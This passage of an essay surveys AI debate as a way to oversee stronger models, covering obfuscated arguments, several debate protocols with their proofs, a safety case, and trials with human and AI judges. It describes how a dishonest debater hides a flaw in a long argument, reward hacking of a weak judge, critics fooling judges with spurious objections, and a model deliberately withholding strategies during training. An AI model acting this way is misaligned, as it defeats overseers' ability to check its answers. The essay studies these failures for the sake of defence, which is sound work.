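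Barnes and colleagues show how the same thing can happen in a counting game. Suppose neither debater can count long ranges exactly, but both can estimate them. Alice gives a total that is 16 too high. She then divides the range in half and gives a total for each half that is about 8 too high, which is too little for Bob to notice. If she continues this way, about 16 of the 1,024 short ranges will contain an error after ten halvings. Bob has to guess which half to dispute each time, so he reaches an error in only about one debate in 64.

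Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. They work as follows:

1. Alice supports a false conclusion with a long argument. Nearly all the steps are true, but the argument needs every one of them.
2. Bob knows by other means that the conclusion is false, so he knows that at least one step is false.
3. Neither of them knows which step it is. All Bob can say about any particular step is that it has a small chance of being false.
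4. The judge picks a step to check, and it is almost certainly true.

The judge would see much the same thing if Alice's argument were sound and Bob were lying. Bob would still say there was an error he couldn't find, and the step the judge checked would again be true.

Checking more steps helps little. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. He checks 100 at random and finds no error. He was certain to find none if the argument is sound, and had a 90 per cent chance of finding none if it isn't. His probability that the argument is sound therefore rises only from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

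The judge also learns little from Bob's failure to find an error, unless the judge knows that Bob would probably have found one if it existed. The same was true of the detectors that failed to find Weber's waves.

Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic, where an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half false. Suppose Colin wants to defend the false claim that the fence is on his land. He picks a fact that neither he nor Ruth knows, such as whether the surveyor started at the gate, and makes two claims:

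- The surveyor started at the gate.
- If the surveyor started at the gate, the fence is on Colin's land.

If the surveyor started there, the second claim is false. If he didn't, the first is false. Ruth knows that exactly one is false, but not which. Colin can then defend each claim with two more, using another unknown fact. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. When he used Post's method to make an endless chain, he relied on facts Ruth knew, such as the rain on Tuesday, so she could immediately reject the "if" statement.

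In a real debate, a claim about the gate would look irrelevant, so Barnes and Christiano describe a strategy that uses relevant sub-claims. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports his answer, and he uses the same strategy to defend each point. He either ends up defending something true or collects so many useful falsehoods that he can easily defend his answer.

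Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, this can be done for all the physics questions they were studying. They give worked examples but no success rate. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that a few capable people could build arguments whose flaws they couldn't find themselves, but not how often an independent physicist would also fail to find them.

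The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious in this way. But an expert may be suspicious only because, after solving many physics problems, he feels that this approach will get messy, and he can't easily turn that feeling into reasons a layperson can check. Honest arguments can look suspicious too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one and already had about 30 sub-claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a sub-claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

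### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so the honest one can look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) turned this approach into a theory. Its example is an AI model drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. One debater, Alice, must write out all her reasoning in steps a person could check. The other, Bob, looks for a mistake, and a human judge considers only the part in dispute. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

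The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the effort of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate. For a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so he does roughly 20 times the work, ignoring a constant factor. He can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also cover judges who may give different answers to the same question, and they checked their main theorem for such judges in Lean.

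This protocol prevents obfuscation because the liar can no longer leave most of her argument unwritten. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that it is prime, with no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these two claims about factors is false, but he can't tell which without information about where the factors are. Writing out a check of every possible factor would take Alice more than 10³⁰⁰ lines.

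Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But the example does show that doubly-efficient debate assumes an honest argument is short enough for a model to write out in full. The original proposal was meant to handle far longer arguments by having the debaters explore only one branch.

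### Putting a probability on every sub-claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to exploring one branch, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains more points the further off his estimate is.

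Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. This lets him reject her claim without saying which sub-claim is false. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1 points. Otherwise she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she knows no more than Bob about where the error is.

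If all ten are true, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same probabilities, she gains 0.1 points whichever sub-claim she picks. This is a small penalty for Bob, who has rejected a true claim by being slightly wrong about each part of it. The protocol therefore increases the rewards in each round by a fixed factor, ρ. It also requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims meets this condition only if ρ is at least 10.

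Honest arguments that depend on many delicate steps will therefore fail even if they are correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. Mathematical proofs are one example, and the paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate the rest.

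The protocol also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim she might have to defend. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Each round must have only a few sub-claims, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

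Another limitation is that the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected it.

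### Penalising fragile arguments

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. As in the prime-counting game, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a person judges the last one. But Bob can also win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims.

Li and colleagues consider a claim that we would accept if most published papers on a topic were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 50 support the claim. If she lied about just one of the 50, that would be enough to overturn her majority, but Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie by checking one of them at random. Even if he checked 25, he would have only an even chance.

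Suppose instead that she says two thirds of the papers, or 66, support the claim. If she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of those reports must be false, because 16 false reports would still leave 50 supporting papers. Bob doesn't need to know which reports are false. If he checks one at random, he has a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false one, slightly more than 1 in 4. Eight such checks will catch her about 90 per cent of the time.

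This idea can be applied to other kinds of argument by giving each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest sum of all the weights that meets this condition. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice is lying, her false sub-claims together weigh at least 1, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

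With 50 supporting papers out of 99, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. With 66, each needs a weight of only 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion also depended on one crucial experiment, which would have a weight of 1, ρ would be about 4.9. Bob would then check the experiment about a fifth of the time and spread his other checks over the papers.

His chance of success shrinks if the sub-claims have sub-claims of their own, because he has to pick a false one at every level. With d levels, he catches a lie with a probability of at least:

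1/ρᵈ

The table shows this guaranteed chance when each claim depends on 99 others in the same way.

| Levels | Two thirds support each claim | 50 of 99 support each claim | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 312,500,000 | about 9.5 billion |

Bob can make up for a small chance of catching a lie by repeating the debate. With five levels and two-thirds majorities, he needs about 3,070 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level.

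The new protocol works for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, and gives a stronger guarantee that holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier. They still assume that an honest Alice can find a way of dividing her claim that isn't too sensitive, and that everyone agrees in advance how the sub-claims determine the conclusion.

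Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which means that one can ask for a judgement but not examine how the person reached it. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels. A checker who wants to be wrong with a probability of at most ε then needs at least this many judgements:

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

For a sensitivity of 4, five levels and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is 922 judgements, including both those Bob predicts himself and those he gets from a person.

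The bound holds because, however a checker with too few judgements divides his attention, there is a set of sub-claims that he is unlikely to look at but whose falsity would overturn the conclusion. He will therefore usually see the same thing whether those sub-claims are true or false.

To get round this limit, researchers would need to know something about how human judgement works. Computer scientists have much stronger methods for checking a program when they can read its code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like code. They leave open whether some weaker knowledge of it would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

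### What debate still needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI agent trained by debate. The agent would do research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work on a question for 12 hours and send back a paper, and the developers would then reset the data centre.

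The case rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low while it is in use, because its training continues.
- So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For example, if the agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is wrong, we should expect about ten wrong actions. The institute assumes that these would be as harmful as possible, so the developers have to show that the agent couldn't sabotage the research with so few.

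UK AISI concedes that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques" and lists several gaps. One is that a model might deliberately avoid some good strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. It might, for instance, keep a counterargument hidden from people by never using it. The debates could then appear to have reached their best level when they hadn't. The institute has ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

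The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to avoid obfuscated arguments. It left a blank space for evidence that real research questions are stable. The later protocol doesn't supply that evidence, because it too requires the questions to be stable. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might still use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, as in the iceberg debate. The institute hopes somebody will combine the two.

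Debate may be unable to check some kinds of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish step-by-step reasoning from learning by generalising from many examples, and say that debate checks only the first. A doctor may recognise an illness because she has seen a thousand cases, without being able to break down her judgement into claims a layperson could check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that research on supervising more capable AI generally assumes that a correct answer comes with some means of certifying it, and argues that the theory should centre on learning instead.

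The institute also wanted more experiments, because most earlier ones had used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with few levels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which no program can mark, to future work, and says this kind of supervision would be most valuable there.

Even a perfect protocol needs judges who are right often enough about the last sub-claim. The institute expects random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not mistakes that many people share, such as a common bias. Developers could check human judgements against known answers in mathematics, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects as well.

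## Does hearing a debate bring human judges closer to the truth? Trials from 2023 to 2026

Debate works only if judges pick the right side more often than not. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking people questions with known answers before and after they read a debate between AI models.

### Ten little-known technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each development, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements. One general pair is about whether anybody has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. A specific pair on the same topic is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United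 States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

Participants first chose between the general statements, and the researchers balanced the sample so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Participants then chose between the specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. In the debate about aircraft, one copy pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other had to argue as if no such aircraft worked, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

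The trial collected 507 judgments in five experiments. In the main experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3 per cent) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about once in 400 experiments. After correcting for their many comparisons, the researchers put the figure at about one in 36.

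The final score is less impressive than the gain, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 of 92 questions right about one time in 11. The participants started below half because the false statements were plausible and fitted a general belief that many people held. After the debate, 35 per cent of the people who had been wrong switched, but only 11 per cent of those who had been right. They weren't just guessing again, since a guesser is equally likely to switch from a right answer as from a wrong one.

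For comparison, another 80 people questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Afterward, 39 people in this arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, had the right answer, two fewer than before.

| Share with the right answer | Right general belief | Wrong general belief | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a debate | 62% | 20% | 41% |
| After a debate | 70% | 44% | 58% |
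| Before a single advocate | 60% | 38% | 51% |
| After a single advocate | 58% | 34% | 49% |

People who heard a single advocate still became much more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores, so the case for preferring debate depends on how much each group changed.

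### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

Galileo and Bellarmine might have disagreed less as evidence accumulated if they had agreed on what counted as evidence. The people in this trial came closer together. Before the debate, those with the right general belief were 42 percentage points more likely to choose the true specific statement than those with the wrong one. Afterwards the gap was 26 points. Most of the gain came from people who started with the wrong general belief, although they had more room to improve. This group was still wrong more often than right, and neither group's change is statistically significant on its own after the correction.

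In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They got 51 per cent right on the first question and 58 per cent on the second. These results don't establish Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the plausible range for the second figure runs from 49 to 67 per cent, and the second question may have been easier.

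In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific factual claims while two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers and cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

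Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The study's abstract reports gains of 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 per cent for sceptics, but these are gains over the single adviser, and the sceptics' gain could be due to chance. The sceptics also started almost as accurate as the others, at 62 per cent compared with 64. General scepticism about COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of which claims a person would get wrong, and the trial can't show whether debate brings the two groups' views closer together.

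It does suggest that confident mistakes are harder to correct. Debates corrected 62 per cent of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50 per cent of those held with moderate confidence, and 33 per cent of those held with high confidence.

The single advisers persuaded people of both truths and falsehoods. People who had been wrong changed their minds three times out of four when an adviser argued for the truth, and people who had been right gave up the right answer about half the time when an adviser argued for a falsehood. Among people with mainstream beliefs, 23 per cent of sessions with an adviser ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

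Rahman and colleagues also checked whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's confidence, as a probability, and the result (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, the latter worse than if they had said 50 per cent every time.

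### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues tested groups of judges, which courts often use. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their answers, without the members ever meeting. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 33 (45.8 per cent) and 47 (65.3 per cent). The 65.3 per cent was the highest score any method reached with human judges, but it was only two groups more than a simple majority achieved.

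Part of the gain from voting is arithmetic. If each of three people is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

This gives 0.37 for p = 0.413, the score of individual judges before the debate, and 0.61 for p = 0.576, their score afterwards. A gain of 16 points for individuals becomes 24 for majorities, because voting raises accuracy when individuals are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are wrong more than half the time. The real groups did not follow these figures exactly, since they drew on several experiments. Voting would magnify the harm from a harmful debate in the same way.

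Discussing a debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people spent three to ten minutes in an online chat with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator. Before the chat, 80 had the right answer. Afterwards 79 did, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. A separate group of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, which could easily be chance.

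### AI judges

Training a model by debate would take an enormous number of verdicts, so developers would like AI judges to give most of them. The table shows how often eight models were right before and after reading the debates in the trial.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
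| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, which left little room for improvement. The small models' answers depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42 per cent when it came second.

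To imitate people with opposite starting points, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. The debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's judges further apart. Their accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the right belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the wrong one. These changes are small, but the same pattern appeared in every experiment with panels of AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the wrong belief, improving from 4 to 20 per cent. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

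Panels of AI judges also discussed the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched sides 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often (26 per cent) than minority judges who were wrong switched to the right one (18 per cent). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could count against the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference does not survive correction for multiple comparisons and was reversed in panels of different models. The tendency to join the majority is much better established.

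When panels were required to agree, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion. The scoring may explain most of this fall, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and about 4 per cent failed. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, which did not have to agree, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

When Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy after a debate was 78.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants.

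### Why it matters whether the judge can see the source

Earlier trials also disagreed, partly because they differed in what the judge could see. Many used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages of text. In 2022, short debates about these passages did not help people. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge, and people did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with AI debaters in 2024, and people who could not see the text answered as many as 88 per cent of the questions correctly. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, an AI model, and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

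Suppose a judge has to decide why a character left home in a story he has no access to. He learns a great deal when a debater quotes the sentence that gives the reason, especially if software confirms that the quotation is genuine. But he could have found that sentence himself if he had been given the story, so his success shows that debaters pass on useful evidence, not that he can tell a good argument from a bad one. By contrast, a person deciding whether the design of a power station is safe may have every document in front of him and still not be able to judge.

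The same doubt applies to the people who learned about Concorde from a debate. They had agreed not to look anything up, and Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming problems and visual puzzles, without hiding any information from them, and asked whether a stronger model's answer was correct. In the debates, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer and why. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only the model that gave the answer. For the other two, debate made no difference.

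The three successful pairs shared two features: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge worked through the problem in at least 67 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed when it had no critic, but in at most 31 per cent when it had one. It treated the critic as a witness and reported what the critic had said, which adds nothing if the critic is no more reliable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could easily test for both features before relying on a debate.

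### Debaters who learn to win

The debaters in all these recent trials were ordinary models told to argue, rather than models trained to win debates. Training a model to win can reward it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Early attempts to train debaters were disappointing, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes itself as the first to show that such training makes judges more accurate.

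*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines how debate affects the answers themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Neither model had access to the correct answers. When the model only presented its solutions, the judge approved more and more of them while fewer were correct. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In the debate version, a second copy of the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

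With debate, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed this much of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

Accuracy also stayed at its peak much longer with debate. This matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop.

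In early experiments, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, because their length impressed the judge. The researchers prevented this by limiting objections to 150 words, though the limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real mistake properly. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections even as the answers improved.

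People have weaknesses too, but neither trial with human judges used debaters trained to exploit them. So the gains of 16 and 7 points may not reliably predict how people would do against a debater that had practised on human judges thousands of times.

### Would one more argument change the verdict?

Neither trial with human judges asked for the judges' opinions after every statement, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had suggested doing. Both trials used three rounds and compared only the judges' answers before and after the debate, so we don't know whether judges made up their minds in the first round or would have changed them again in a fourth.

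There is better evidence for AI judges. Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements and found that, for the three pairs that benefited from debate, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. Almost all of the benefit came from a single independent objection. Elasky and colleagues were labelling finished answers, however, and rounds may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

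None of the trials described here followed up with the judges days or weeks later, and none gave people a new argument to see whether it would reverse their verdict. The closest test was the online chat, after which 13 of 127 people changed their answers, almost equally in both directions. But they were hearing from other judges, who mostly knew no more than they did. A strong new argument from a debater might have had a larger effect.

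Some verdicts seem to depend on who speaks last. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's last statement without facing a reply. This is a reason to have both debaters write at the same time, as in the trial of the ten technologies. But Llama's bias towards the first argument shows that this doesn't remove every effect of order.

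### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can tell whether a debate brought judges closer to the truth only if they already know the truth. They therefore use questions with known answers, much as Weber's critics tested their detectors with pulses of known energy. Collins asked whether an artificial pulse was enough like a gravitational wave, and one can likewise ask whether these questions are enough like real disputes. Learning about Concorde and correcting a mistake about American aviation policy is much simpler than judging an argument with a thousand steps. Carro and colleagues accept that their questions are difficult only because they are unfamiliar. They also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them.

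Many of the judgments developers want help with have no answer key. The researchers' summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a program that passes all its tests but that other programmers would struggle to maintain. Moral questions are harder because people may not even agree on what would make an answer right. In the study of moral dilemmas, the researchers could measure only how often each side won, not the judge's accuracy. The models won more often when they defended a position they had favoured beforehand. But another model, comparing the arguments directly, rated those that went against a debater's own position as better.

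Researchers can still test whether judges with opposite beliefs end up agreeing, and whether they would reach the same verdict if the speakers changed places. A verdict that changed when the speakers did would be a good reason to distrust the debate. Agreement between the judges would be only weak evidence in its favour, since the AI panels often came closer to agreement because the minority gave way, whether or not it was right.
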